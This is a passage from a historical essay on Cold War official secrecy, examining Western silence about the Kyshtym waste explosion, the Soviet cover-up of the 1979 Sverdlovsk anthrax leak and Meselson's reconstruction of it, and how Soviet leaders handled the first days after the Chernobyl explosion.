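Western officials sincerely doubted that nuclear waste had exploded. The best evidence is what they told each other in private, where they had no public to mislead. In a secret 1978 memo, one official called a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event". According to the NRC file, the Department of Energy's waste specialists thought that a nuclear accident had happened but that waste could not have exploded.

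The specialists wrongly judged Soviet waste tanks by their own, which turned out to have hazards too. Myers admitted in his letter that the department had no concrete information about Soviet waste practices in the late 1950s, and then assumed that they were similar to American ones. But the acetate in Mayak's waste came from a process that no Western plant used. Stratton and colleagues assumed that the Soviets would keep the waste cool because they knew how to. Understanding Society sensibly objects that a badly run plant may fail to cool its tanks even if its staff know how.

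The people responsible for American nuclear waste had an obvious reason to prefer the conclusion that waste cannot explode. Even if they were sincere, this may have contributed to their confidence and may help explain why they were so slow to change their minds.

Disbelief about the cause is a poor explanation for silence about the accident. The government could have announced that a serious accident had probably occurred in the Urals and that it did not know why, which is roughly what Myers told Udall. The arguments about the cause also began with Medvedev's article, so they cannot explain the 18 years of silence before it.

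### Were the sources worth protecting?

The CIA gave three legal grounds for its deletions and refusals in 1977: classified material, the protection of intelligence sources and methods, and personal privacy. The second is easy to believe, because Soviet citizens took a risk when they talked to Westerners, and a detail about a workplace or a journey might have identified them. The agency still removes such details from old reports. In 2018 the National Security Archive published Cold War interviews with informants on the Soviet nuclear programme, and some of the sources were completely unknown because the CIA had deleted the information about them.

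The aerial photography was even more sensitive at first. In July 1957 the CIA told one of its analysts to list atomic targets in Siberia and central Asia for the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. According to the analyst's CIA memoir, *Mission to Birch Woods*, the programme was so secret that this work had to be done in a separate secure area called the Blue Room.

This explains why the CIA kept the reports and photographs to itself, but it does not fully explain the silence. The Soviets shot down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk on 1 May 1960 and put its pilot on trial, so the flights were no longer a secret. Newspapers in Copenhagen and Vienna had already reported an accident. An American official could have said that the government had reason to believe these reports, without naming anyone or publishing a photograph. Moscow might still have looked for the source, but a statement would have been much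 less risky than releasing the documents.

It is also possible that nobody considered making a statement. Intelligence reports are secret from the start and stay secret unless somebody acts to release them. If so, the American silence, like much of the Soviet silence, resulted largely from default secrecy and only partly from a choice.

### Did the CIA hide the accident to protect the nuclear industry?

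Many accounts state as fact that the CIA learned of the accident in 1959 and hid it to protect the young American nuclear industry. Rabl makes a similar claim and adds that the government wanted to avoid questions about safety at Hanford, but cites no document that records either motive.

The claim goes back to Pollock's request. Critical Mass accused the CIA of secrecy in November 1977, but NZPA's report does not mention a motive. The usual version, which includes the motive, is credited to Anna Gyorgy, whose *No Nukes* (1979) was a handbook for opponents of nuclear power. She is said to have used the Freedom of Information Act to see the files, but Pollock had already obtained CIA files under the Act in 1977. Two of the reports in Pollock's files fit the date of 1959, although the earliest is from May 1958.

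The released documents show that the CIA had reports of a serious accident and did not publish them, but they do not show why. None of the reports from 1958 to 1961 mentions the American nuclear industry, and nothing the CIA gave Pollock records a decision to keep the accident from the public. One of the 15 withheld documents could record such a decision, but their reference numbers suggest that most are also informant reports, which would be unlikely to include it.

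The strongest evidence for the claim is the memo of October 1978, which gave the domestic argument over nuclear power as a reason for saying nothing. But the CIA did not release it until 2009, so a claim made in the 1970s cannot have been based on it. The memo is also weaker evidence than it first appears. The panel wanted to publish an account to correct exaggerated stories, and the memo's author believed that waste could not explode. Saying so officially would have helped the industry, at least on waste, although the industry would not have welcomed confirmation of a reactor accident either. The author's stated worry was that the CIA would be drawn into the dispute, which does not mean the agency wanted either side to win.

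Still, the suspicion about the industry was reasonable. Udall's first reaction to the CIA reports was to ask about American waste, the question a protective official would have feared. Soran and Stillman wrote that the allegations "bear heavily on the whole question of nuclear waste disposal in the US". Hill had an interest too, since his organisation was running the Windscale plutonium works when a reactor there caught fire in October 1957. After 1976, concern about nuclear power at home probably made officials readier to dismiss Medvedev and less willing to publish what they had.

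For the years before that, the claim that officials kept quiet to protect the nuclear industry is only a guess. Supporting it would require a document from around 1960 in which one official suggested telling the public about the accident and another refused because of the effect on American nuclear power. The closest document found so far is the 1978 memo, which was written after Medvedev had made the accident public.

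## How was the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak explained away?

The American government accused Moscow over the Sverdlovsk outbreak less than a year after it began, so Soviet officials could not keep quiet as they had about the Urals explosion. They blamed infected meat, and later added dates, villages and numbers of patients to the story. Some Western scientists who knew the subject well found this account plausible for most of the 1980s.

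### Meat or air

Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. The bacterium that causes it forms spores that can lie dormant for decades. People catch the disease through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* puts the death rate without treatment at about 10 per cent for skin infections and 25 to 60 per cent for gut infections. Inhaled anthrax usually kills within days unless the patient quickly gets the right antibiotics. According to *The Effects of Anthrax Lethal Toxin on Host Barrier Function*, immune cells in the lungs swallow the spores and carry them to lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, where they germinate. The illness resembles flu at first. A few days later the patient suddenly becomes short of breath, and by then it is generally too late for treatment to work.

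The argument over Sverdlovsk was largely about how the victims had caught anthrax. Contaminated meat infects the gut of people who eat it or the skin of people who handle it. Dozens of people in one district were unlikely to inhale spores at about the same time unless something had put a cloud of them in the air.

The military opened a laboratory near Sverdlovsk in 1949, at a site known as Compound 19, and within 15 years the city had grown around it. The Ministry of Defence still upgraded the site in the 1960s to make anthrax spores by the ton. Workers grew the bacteria in vats, dried them to make them form spores, added chemicals to stop the spores clumping and ground them into a powder fine enough to reach deep into the lungs. Filters cleaned the exhaust air before it left through a 25-metre chimney.

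Scientific American's account of the accident relies on interviews and defectors' statements, because no foreigner has been inside the facility. On 2 April 1979 the day crew removed two filters from a dryer to check them. The crew later claimed to have told the operations centre not to use that dryer, but the night crew did not get the message and switched it on. Another filter clogged and burst, and the crew needed three hours to shut everything down. In an interview with PBS Frontline, Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the civilian part of the weapons programme, also blamed a filter that workers forgot to replace. Many early reports described an explosion, but Biosafety Now's *Correcting The Congressional Testimony of Dr. David Morens* points out that there was none.

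The plant was a bigger secret than the accident. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention allowed defensive research but not making tons of anthrax powder meant to be inhaled, and an honest account of the leak would have had to mention the industrial dryers used to make that powder.

### Building the story

According to Scientific American, Compound 19's commander reported the accident to the Ministry of Defence in Moscow, which told him to keep quiet. Nobody in the military told the local health authorities. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later led the main study of the outbreak, suspects that the lie began below the ministry. In the Statecraft interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he argued that a general who had just killed nearly a hundred citizens would be unlikely to tell his superiors. Both accounts are second-hand, and they differ on whether Moscow knew the truth from the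 start.

City doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the release. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* describes how newspapers and posters then warned people about uninspected meat and sick animals, while inspectors at road checkpoints burned uninspected meat coming from the south. Clinics offered a vaccine to 59,000 people, and about 80 per cent of them had at least one dose. Other measures made little sense if the cause was meat. Fire brigades washed trees and the outsides of buildings in the district where most patients lived, and workers asphalted several unpaved streets.

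The meat story was persuasive partly because some of it was true. Anthrax had existed in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle had died of it south of the city that spring. In 1980 Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals reported these deaths and reported that people had fallen ill after eating the meat. A law magazine described a woman who had committed a crime by dumping her dead cow in a well.

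The same leak probably infected the animals. The Soviet account dated their outbreak to late March, before the spores escaped, but the earliest diagnosed animal deaths that Meselson's team later found were on 5 April.

After the KGB seized the hospital records, the best medical evidence left was the preserved tissue and the notes on 42 autopsies kept by the local pathologists who had performed them. The pathologists and foreign colleagues published their findings in March 1993. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that the victims had inhaled the spores. The tissue showed bleeding and damage in the lymph nodes of the chest, as expected when spores enter through the lungs.

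### How the news got out

The first published report of the leak, in October 1979, named the wrong city. *Possev*, a Russian émigré magazine in Frankfurt, wrote that thousands had died in Novosibirsk after an accident with bacteria, and the British magazine *Now!* made it a cover story. In January 1980 *Possev* published a more detailed article that placed the accident in Sverdlovsk, and the German tabloid *Bild Zeitung* put the story on its front page.

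The January article described an explosion at a military settlement called Number 19 and said that 30 to 40 people then died every day for a month. There was no explosion, and the implied death toll was more than ten times too high. But the article said that a north wind had carried the bacteria over the village of Kashino and that the first deaths came on 4 April. Meselson's team later found that the wind had been northerly, that sheep at Kashino had caught anthrax and that the first recorded patient had fallen ill on 4 April.

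American intelligence had its own émigré sources. On 15 October 1979 the CIA summarised a report of 40 to 60 deaths at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk and concluded the evidence was insufficient. Wampler and Blanton recount that analysts then went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from that spring. The analysts found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

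By March 1980 the agencies were confident of the cause. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* stated that an accident at the military facility had caused an outbreak, probably of inhaled anthrax. The committee argued that infecting so many victims would have taken more spores than any peaceful purpose required, and that the Soviets probably still had an active weapons programme there. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved but saw too little evidence of current production.

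The committee's contrast between the official silence and Moscow's usual announcements of natural epidemics was a weak argument. A local newspaper had published three articles on anthrax in April 1979, and people who knew the Soviet system said that secrecy about epidemics was normal.

### The accusation of March 1980

The American ambassador raised the matter in Moscow on 17 March, while the treaty's members were meeting in Geneva to review it. A spokesman in Washington made it public the next day. The Soviet government replied on 20 March, a day before the conference ended. In the reply, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980), it admitted "an ordinary outbreak, arising from natural causes", and blamed meat sold without veterinary checks. It also accused the United States of inventing a pretext to cast doubt on the treaty.

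The American government was unsure how to respond. A State Department spokesman called the Soviet explanation "plausible", according to Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?*, but senior officials then said they were not satisfied with it. In Britain, the Foreign Office minister Douglas Hurd told Parliament in April that "some features of the reports remain puzzling" (Hansard, 1980).

Even so, Washington had spoken up about five months after the CIA's first report, whereas it had kept quiet about Kyshtym for almost 20 years. The treaty was an important reason. The Kyshtym waste explosion had broken no international agreement, but a leak of weapons anthrax would mean that Moscow was violating one the United States had also signed. The American diplomat who received the Soviet reply said his government had to raise the matter before the conference ended.

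The United States also risked less by raising questions about Sverdlovsk than it would have in 1957, when it had plutonium plants and waste tanks of its own. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so questions about a Soviet germ plant were unlikely to lead to questions about an American one. Relations were already bad after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, so another quarrel would do less damage.

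Some of the people involved in the accusation plainly did not want it, so calling it propaganda would be too simple. In *Congressional Consultations on BW Convention Compliance Question*, Earle (1980), who ran the government's arms control agency, described briefing leaders of Congress that March and asking them for restraint. One senator feared that Moscow would see a deliberate American plot, and a congressman said it was "too bad we had another problem." The United States never made the formal complaint that the treaty allowed.

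### Why good scientists believed in the meat

Zhores Medvedev, who had exposed the Kyshtym accident, was among the sceptics. He had read the CIA's files on the Urals and thought the agency judged information about the Soviet Union poorly. *Russian germ war fiasco* (Medvedev, July 1980) traced the Western press reports back to *Possev* and pointed out their mistakes. Medvedev concluded that Washington's "new intelligence" was just details from the same articles. He was wrong, but he could not have known about the satellite pictures.

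Medvedev thought that either tainted meat or wool or a laboratory accident had caused the outbreak, and that there was no published evidence of a weapon. Anthrax was common enough in the Urals for the country to need a vaccine, and making one meant growing the bacteria in quantity, so a leak could have come from legal work. He also worried about how others would use the story of the outbreak, which had helped persuade the US House of Representatives to support new chemical weapons.

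His best argument was the length of the epidemic, which had lasted more than a month. Inhaled anthrax was thought to develop quickly, so a single cloud should have produced new patients for only a few days. Contaminated meat could explain the longer epidemic because families would eat it on different days. American analysts had noticed the same problem and suggested that people first inhaled spores and later ate contaminated beef.

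Meselson, whom the CIA asked for advice in 1980, also found the Soviet explanation at least plausible, largely because of the timing. An American physicist who was living in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 told him he had seen nothing unusual. Meselson also worked out that four of the villages with sick animals lay in a straight line, but at the time he thought they might simply be along a road.

Matthew Meselson decided that somebody had to go to Sverdlovsk and look. His first plan to go fell through after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. In 1986 he met four doctors in Moscow who had worked on the outbreak. When he told American officials afterwards that the Soviet story "seemed to hang together", the State Department complained that he had not asked tough questions.

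In April 1988 Soviet scientists presented the story in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They said that 79 of the 96 patients had anthrax of the gut, that 64 of those had died, and that the other 17 patients had anthrax of the skin. They attributed the high proportion of male victims to men getting the largest portion of meat, and to drinking, which had given some of them ulcers or gastritis that made infection easier. The CIA called this a fabrication. In August the Soviet foreign ministry gave the American embassy a 21-page analysis of the outbreak, according to a State Department cable.

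Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. He later told Statecraft that he "had no great belief at the time." His public statements were firmer, although he kept asking for an independent investigation in the city.

By then the American government had also damaged its own credibility. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration charged that Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia were attacking people with a toxin known as "yellow rain". Meselson and others discredited the charge, and the battlefield samples turned out to be the pollen-filled droppings of jungle bees, as Wade (1994) recounts in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public booklet of 1986, presented the toxin charges alongside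 the case against the Soviet germ programme, which made it easy to doubt both, even though the evidence about Sverdlovsk was separate and much better. The yellow rain affair cannot explain the doubts of 1980, but it gave sceptics a good reason to keep them.

### What Yeltsin admitted

The official story began to lose credibility at home. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the weapons programme, defected to Britain. Within months Soviet officials were arguing over how much to tell the West about Sverdlovsk, according to the National Security Archive. In 1990 the Russian press began publishing interviews with local doctors who doubted that meat had caused the outbreak. Officials at the military facility answered that they had been developing a better vaccine in 1979 and knew of no leak.

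On 27 May 1992 a Moscow newspaper quoted Russian President Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". Asked why he had kept quiet for so long, he replied that nobody had asked him. He added that the head of the KGB had once ordered the production facilities scrapped, but that the military had moved them to another region instead.

Yeltsin admitted the leak but gave no details, and the chairman of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament soon said he doubted it had happened. Yeltsin's admission was useful evidence, but he had a grudge against the Soviet system, and the admission did not show where the spores came from.

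### Finding the victims

Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. It included Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist and Meselson's wife, and Olga Yampolskaya, a doctor who had treated victims in intensive care and had been one of the four at the Moscow talks. Without the hospital records, they had to reconstruct the list of patients from other sources:

| Source | What it provided |
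|---|---|
| Government list for compensating families | Names, birth years and addresses of 68 people who died |
| Household interviews, led by Guillemin | Workplaces and movements of 43 of the dead and 9 survivors |
| Gravestones | 61 names that were also on the government list |
| Pathologists' notes | 42 autopsies that found anthrax |
| Hospital lists | About 110 patients, 48 of them recorded as dead |
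| Full medical histories | 5 survivors |

The government list, which helped replace the evidence the KGB had taken, was based on the KGB's own records. The team removed three people whose tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man. That left 66 dead and 11 survivors. The true death toll may be higher. The 2026 paper *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who claimed about 105 deaths.

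### One day's wind

Most of the 77 patients lived and worked in the south of the city, but nine neither lived nor worked there. Five of the nine had attended military reserve classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began at 8.30 a.m. on Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening. If they caught anthrax at the base, they must have caught it during the daytime that week.

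The team therefore mapped where people had probably been during the day. For the 66 patients whose home and workplace it knew, it put most workers at their workplaces, reservists at the base, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home. This placed 57 of the 66 in a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked elsewhere but lived in the strip, so the team moved them to their homes, which made 60. This made the pattern slightly neater, but it was already clear without them. Of the remaining six, three, including a truck driver and a telephone worker, had jobs that could have taken them into the strip.

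A ceramics factory stood in the strip nearly three kilometres from Compound 19. About 450 people made pipes in one large building there, and ten of them, roughly 2 per cent, were among the patients.

The team then compared the strip with weather reports from the city's airport. A wind from the north-north-west would have carried spores along the strip. Between the start of the reserve classes and the first illnesses, the wind blew from that direction only on 2 April, when the airport reported it from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. For the rest of the month, it accounted for fewer than 2 per cent of reports.

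Livestock had died in six villages, all on a southward extension of the same line. The furthest, Abramovo, was 50 kilometres from Compound 19. Seven sheep and a cow died there, starting on 5 April, but nobody fell ill. The team calculated that the dose at Abramovo was less than a tenth of the dose at the ceramics factory, which suggests that sheep are more susceptible than people.

The chairman of Yeltsin's disarmament committee had objected that a leak at Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close by. But a cloud spreads sideways as it drifts, so it reaches more people even as it gets thinner. The team calculated that between 300 metres and 3 kilometres from the source, the dose along the middle of the cloud fell by a factor of 40, while the total dose across its width fell by a factor of only 4.

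Inhaled spores could also explain the long epidemic. In old experiments on monkeys, spores had survived in the lungs for weeks, and some animals fell ill as late as 90 days after inhaling them. Among the victims who died in Sverdlovsk, symptoms most often began 9 or 10 days after 2 April, and the longest delay was 43 days. The epidemic's length had seemed to be the strongest evidence for the meat story because textbooks, relying on very few human cases, had underestimated this delay.

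The study concluded that anthrax escaped into the air from the military facility during the day on 2 April and caused the outbreak. The victims' movements, the wind and the animal cases all fit this conclusion, which makes it very hard to dispute. But the timing is hard to reconcile with the story of the missing filters. If a night shift started the dryer on the evening of 2 April, the release would have come too late to infect the reservists and probably too late to match the wind. Perhaps the crew had removed the filters a day earlier, or the shift began in the afternoon.

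### Milligrams or kilograms?

The map could not show what Compound 19 had been doing, so people who wanted to know whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty argued about how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson's team worked backwards from the dose the pipe workers had inhaled. It began with an American estimate that 8,000 spores would kill half the people who inhaled them. Experiments on more than 1,200 monkeys suggested that susceptibility varies enormously, so a dose of nine spores would kill 2 per cent. For each worker to inhale nine spores, Compound 19 must have released about 4 billion, which weigh a few milligrams. Different assumptions gave a figure 150 times higher, or nearly a gram.

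The estimated amount was small enough to have come from lawful research. American weapons experts rejected the estimate, and William Patrick, a veteran of the old American programme, recalled that they had "hooted" at it. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated up to 10 kilograms. Wade asked why Moscow would have lied so elaborately about a mere research accident, although Soviet officials also kept much less serious matters secret.

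The disagreement over how much anthrax escaped matters less than it seems to, because a factory producing tons could easily leak only a gram. Statements about production by Yeltsin, Alibekov and other insiders are better evidence of a treaty breach.

### Later tests and Russian denials

In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in the Russian defence ministry, said that foreign experts had found four strains of anthrax in the victims, and argued that a single military release could not explain this. He also said that nobody at the base, Compound 19, had fallen ill. This is false, because the government's own list of the dead includes five people who lived there.

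The claim about strains had some basis, since genetic tests published that year found signs of a mixture in some of the preserved tissue. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, used newer methods on samples from two victims. Only 1.2 per cent of the DNA they read matched anthrax, but they could still reconstruct nearly all of the bacterium's genome. They found a natural Russian strain with no sign of genetic engineering, and no mixture in either victim. The other samples contained too little DNA to test in this way, so more than one strain could still have been involved. A mixture would not rule out the plant as the source, however, because the plant could have kept several strains.

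Russia has since gone back on most of Yeltsin's 1992 admission, including his confession to an offensive biological weapons programme. According to Scientific American, the government has maintained since Vladimir Putin came to power that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever had such a programme, and that all the work was defensive. The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak* reports that Russia still treats the cause of the outbreak as an open question.

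## Who knew what in the first three days at Chernobyl?

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1.23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986, and Soviet television announced the accident on Monday evening. Different people were at fault at different times in between, so this was not a single cover-up. The plant's managers sent Moscow reassuring reports on the first day, which left the leaders badly misinformed. The leaders knew much more by the time they chose to say almost nothing. Enough secret documents have since become public to show roughly when each group was at fault.

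### The director's report

The reactor exploded during a safety test that electricity controllers in Kyiv had delayed from the day shift to the night shift. When the crew pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods made the power surge instead. Engineers had known about the flaw since 1983. Anatoly Dyatlov, who was running the test, insisted afterwards that the reactor was intact and that a water tank had blown up. The chief engineer and Viktor Bryukhanov, the plant's director, repeated this version, according to *Władze Związku Sowieckiego wobec katastrofy czarnobylskiej* (Dworaczek, 2020), a Polish study of how the Soviet leadership handled the accident.

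Later that morning Bryukhanov signed a secret report for his superiors, *On the Accident at V. I. Lenin Chernobyl NPP* (Bryukhanov, 1986). It listed one person dead, one missing and 34 under observation. He wrote that radiation in Pripyat, the plant workers' city about three kilometres away, was 4 to 14 microroentgens a second at 3 a.m. and fell to 2 to 4 by 7 a.m. He gave the level right next to the accident as "up to 1000". He described the situation in the city as normal.

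The radiation level was not normal even by Bryukhanov's own figures. Two microroentgens a second is about 7 milliroentgens an hour, several hundred times the natural background. His figure of 1,000 microroentgens a second is also suspiciously round. Dworaczek attributes the low readings to instruments with a limited range, so 1,000 was probably the top of the scale. In that case the true level was at least 1,000, not "up to" 1,000 as Bryukhanov wrote. Two days later, officials in Moscow heard a figure of 1,000 roentgens near the reactor. If that was an hourly rate, it was nearly 300 times as high as his, though the two measurements may come from different spots.

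Bryukhanov may have sincerely believed that the reactor had survived. But Vladimir Gubarev, the science editor of *Pravda*, visited the area from 4 to 9 May and wrote to the party leadership that the radiation situation in Pripyat had been clear within an hour. His letter is in the National Security Archive's *Чернобыльская катастрофа в документах Политбюро ЦК КПСС* (1986), a set of Politburo papers in Russian. Gubarev may have exaggerated, since he also complained that civil defence had no working radiation meters. But somebody was taking readings in the city by 3 a.m., because Bryukhanov quoted them.

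### What Moscow heard on Saturday

Vladimir Marin, who dealt with nuclear energy for the Communist Party, was the first person in Moscow to learn of the accident. Bryukhanov told him by telephone that everything was under control. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, heard at 6 a.m. and rang Gorbachev, who called a special session of the Politburo for Monday. Dworaczek infers that Gorbachev had heard nothing that seemed to justify interrupting the members' weekend.

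Alexei Makukhin, the first deputy energy minister, wrongly told the party's Central Committee that the fire was out and that nobody needed to evacuate Pripyat. In *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS*, Makukhin (1986) gave 3.30 a.m. as the time the fire ended and added that staff were working to cool the core, which assumed that the core was still in place. The advice against evacuation came from a Health Ministry department that was relying on the plant's low readings. Somebody wrote Gorbachev's name by hand on Makukhin's note.

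Makukhin took his description of the damage from Bryukhanov, yet the two men's reports did not match. Bryukhanov wrote that the fire burned until 6 a.m. Both reported 34 people in medical care, but Bryukhanov wrote that nine were firefighters, while Makukhin wrote that 25 were. Even a reader who knew nothing about reactors could have seen from these discrepancies that the information was unreliable.

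Soviet leaders later stressed how little they had known at first, a claim that served their interests. Gorbachev recalled that on the first day nobody in the leadership realised that the reactor had exploded. Ryzhkov's remarks at Monday's closed session are better evidence. He said that Saturday's information had been "more or less calm" and that officials who flew to the site had found the situation worse. He was talking to colleagues who had seen the same reports, so he had little to gain by pretending.

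### Thirty-six hours in Pripyat

Some reports on Saturday morning, including ones from the army, did treat the accident as serious. Before noon Ryzhkov appointed a government commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister. Its members reached Chernobyl that day, and several flew over the reactor in a helicopter and saw the destruction. General Vladimir Pikalov, who commanded the army's chemical troops, drove into the plant to measure the radiation himself.

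At 8 p.m. on Saturday, the Ukrainian government secretly ordered preparations to evacuate Pripyat with 1,125 buses, according to *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*, a guide to the Soviet documents by Higginbotham, a historian of the accident. The buses drove through the night and arrived early on Sunday. At about 7 a.m. the commission gave Moscow the bad news. On the advice of civil defence officers, Shcherbina decided to move everyone out that afternoon, and Ryzhkov approved. The evacuation began about 36 hours after the explosion, and more than 44,000 people left within a few hours.

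Gubarev thought most of this delay was inexcusable. He wrote that local leaders should have ordered the evacuation themselves, under instructions that had existed for 25 years, and that everyone could have left the danger zone on foot by the time the commission arrived. "But nobody took responsibility," he wrote. He was writing three weeks later and did not have to worry about causing a stampede, but the rules he cited did give the decision to local leaders.

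The plant's false reports cannot explain the whole delay. The last 17 of the 36 hours came after the Ukrainian government had started gathering buses. By then, senior officials at the scene knew that the readings were higher than the plant had reported. They still did not publicly warn the people of Pripyat on Saturday night, though advising them to stay indoors would have taken almost no effort.

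### A forecast on Sunday afternoon

Early on Sunday afternoon the Central Committee received a report from Yuri Izrael, who ran the state weather and environment service. Using measurements from both days, he described heavy radioactive contamination of the air, which the wind had carried in all directions. He also predicted that foreign countries would detect it. Dworaczek argues that after this report the leadership could no longer take the accident lightly.

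From that point, ignorance is a poor excuse for the silence. On Tuesday the leaders were still pressing Izrael for clear and reliable figures, but they could have issued a warning without knowing how much radioactive material had escaped or why. The Politburo still waited until Monday to meet, as scheduled.

### The argument in the Politburo

The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986) translates the working record of that meeting. Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary responsible for energy, spoke first and mixed accurate information with serious errors. He said that Unit 4 was lost and would have to be buried, and that 130 people with radiation exposure were in Moscow. He also said that the crew had been following the regulations and that the radioactive cloud had spread 60 kilometres. Ryzhkov immediately added that it had reached Vilnius, nearly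 500 kilometres away, the day before. The chief of the general staff then said the cloud was moving south and west, although Vilnius is to the north-west.

The party official Vadim Medvedev (not the biologist of the same surname who exposed Kyshtym) also took notes that day. In *Политбюро, 28 апреля 1986 года*, Medvedev (1986) described the briefing as alarming but rather thin, and added that it gave a wrong idea of the scale of the tragedy. He must have written at least the last remark later, because it begins "as it subsequently turned out".

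Gorbachev then asked what to do about informing people. Dolgikh replied that they had to finish containing the radiation, which sounds like a suggestion to wait. But Gorbachev said, "We should issue a statement quickly," and several members backed him, including the head of the KGB. Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser who later became the main champion of Gorbachev's policy of openness, said that the sooner they announced the accident the better. Nobody in the record argued for keeping it secret altogether.

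The Politburo discussed foreign reaction in two short exchanges. Anatoly Dobrynin, who had just returned from 24 years as ambassador in Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway, which gave the Politburo a practical reason to speak. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested specially informing friendly countries, because they bought Soviet equipment for their own nuclear plants. Gorbachev answered that they should inform the Soviet public first.

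Gromyko also wanted the announcement worded so that it would not cause "excessive anxiety or panic". The record shows no objection to this, and no proposal to tell people to stay indoors, avoid fresh milk or take iodine tablets. Boris Yeltsin, then the party chief in Moscow, came closest to suggesting a precaution when he asked whether they should stop outsiders from entering the area under the cloud.

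### The alarm at Forsmark

That same Monday morning, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a nuclear power station on the Swedish coast more than 1,200 kilometres from Chernobyl. The Swedes at first suspected their own reactors. They evacuated the area before they knew where the radiation came from, as Gubarev pointedly told the Soviet leadership in his letter. High readings elsewhere in Sweden ruled out a leak at Forsmark, and the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Experts in Stockholm soon worked out most of what had happened, according to the National Security Archive.

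Sweden may deserve only part of the credit it often gets for forcing Moscow to disclose the accident. Sweden does not appear in the Politburo record. The record also has no starting time for the meeting, but its most recent readings are from 9 a.m., so the meeting probably took place while the Swedes were still trying to find the source. According to Dworaczek, the leaders agreed there to put the announcement on that evening's television news. If so, they decided because they expected detection, as Izrael and Dobrynin had warned, rather than because a foreign government had already caught them. However, the published record is incomplete, and the Swedish alarm would at least have made it much harder to reverse the decision.

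Foreign diplomats who asked about the accident on Monday learned little, despite the decision to announce it. Swedish officials asked the Soviet side for an explanation and did not get one. Zbigniew Szałajda, a deputy prime minister of Poland, learned slightly more when he reached Ryzhkov by telephone that evening. Ryzhkov confirmed that there had been an accident at a nuclear power station, but could not or would not say more.

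Dobrynin had also overestimated how quickly the Americans learned of the accident. A CIA memo in the National Security Archive's collection indicates that the agency found out only on 28 April, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement.

### What the announcement left out

The announcement was the twenty-first item on that evening's television news. In the English version given in RFE/RL's *Breaking The News*, it begins "There has been an accident at the Chornobyl nuclear power station", then says that one reactor had been damaged, the injured were getting help and the government had set up a commission. The text gave no date, so a viewer would not have learned that the accident had happened almost three days earlier.

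Several of the missing facts had come up in the Politburo the same day. On Tuesday the leaders approved a second, fuller statement, which still left out some of them:

| | What the Politburo heard on 28 April | Announced on 28 April | Announced on 29 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Unit 4 lost and to be buried | One reactor damaged | Building partly destroyed, some radioactive material released |
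| Deaths | One dead, one missing | Nothing | Two dead |
| Evacuation | About 40,000 people from Pripyat | Nothing | People living nearest the plant had left |
| Radiation | 1,000 roentgens near the reactor, 230 milliroentgens in the city | Nothing | "Stabilised" |
| Spread | As far as Vilnius | Nothing | Nothing |
| Precautions | None in the record | None | None |

The people who issued Monday's statement knew considerably more than they disclosed. They could fairly have left out the cause, which was still guesswork, but they had no such reason to leave out the evacuation. One Ukrainian paper printed the news between the football results and a report on a chess tournament, and *Izvestia*, a national daily, did not print it until Wednesday.

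Park attributes Tuesday's statement to pressure from foreign diplomats and a wish to play down the accident at home. The leaders had heard a much grimmer account at a briefing that morning. In his diary, *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*, Politburo member Vorotnikov (1986) quotes Dolgikh as calling the situation "catastrophic" and the reactor "practically destroyed".

The Politburo approved separate texts for foreign leaders. Ambassadors were to explain that contamination had spread to the west, north and south, and that levels were slightly above the permitted norms but not high enough to require special protection. Soviet citizens, who lived much closer to the reactor, heard only that the situation had stabilised.

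Gorbachev also told the Politburo to say that the plant had been under renovation, "so it doesn't reflect badly on our reactor equipment," as quoted in Cassidy's *Chernobyl at 40* (2026). Cassidy does not date the meeting, but says that Ryzhkov proposed the three separate texts later in the same discussion, which suggests that it took place on 29 April. The remark does not appear in the record of the 28th.

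### Two deaths that nobody believed

On 1 May *Pravda* printed a government statement that two people had died and 197 had gone to hospital, 49 of whom had left. In it the government also complained of Western rumours that thousands were dead. The Gorbachev Foundation's *Май 1986* reproduces the text. Gorbachev corrected the draft that the Politburo approved on 30 April, and he crossed out the word "already" in the sentence about those 49 patients, so he was clearly paying attention to the passage on casualties. That same day, according to Higginbotham, the Ukrainian health ministry counted 468 people in hospital, 79 of them children.

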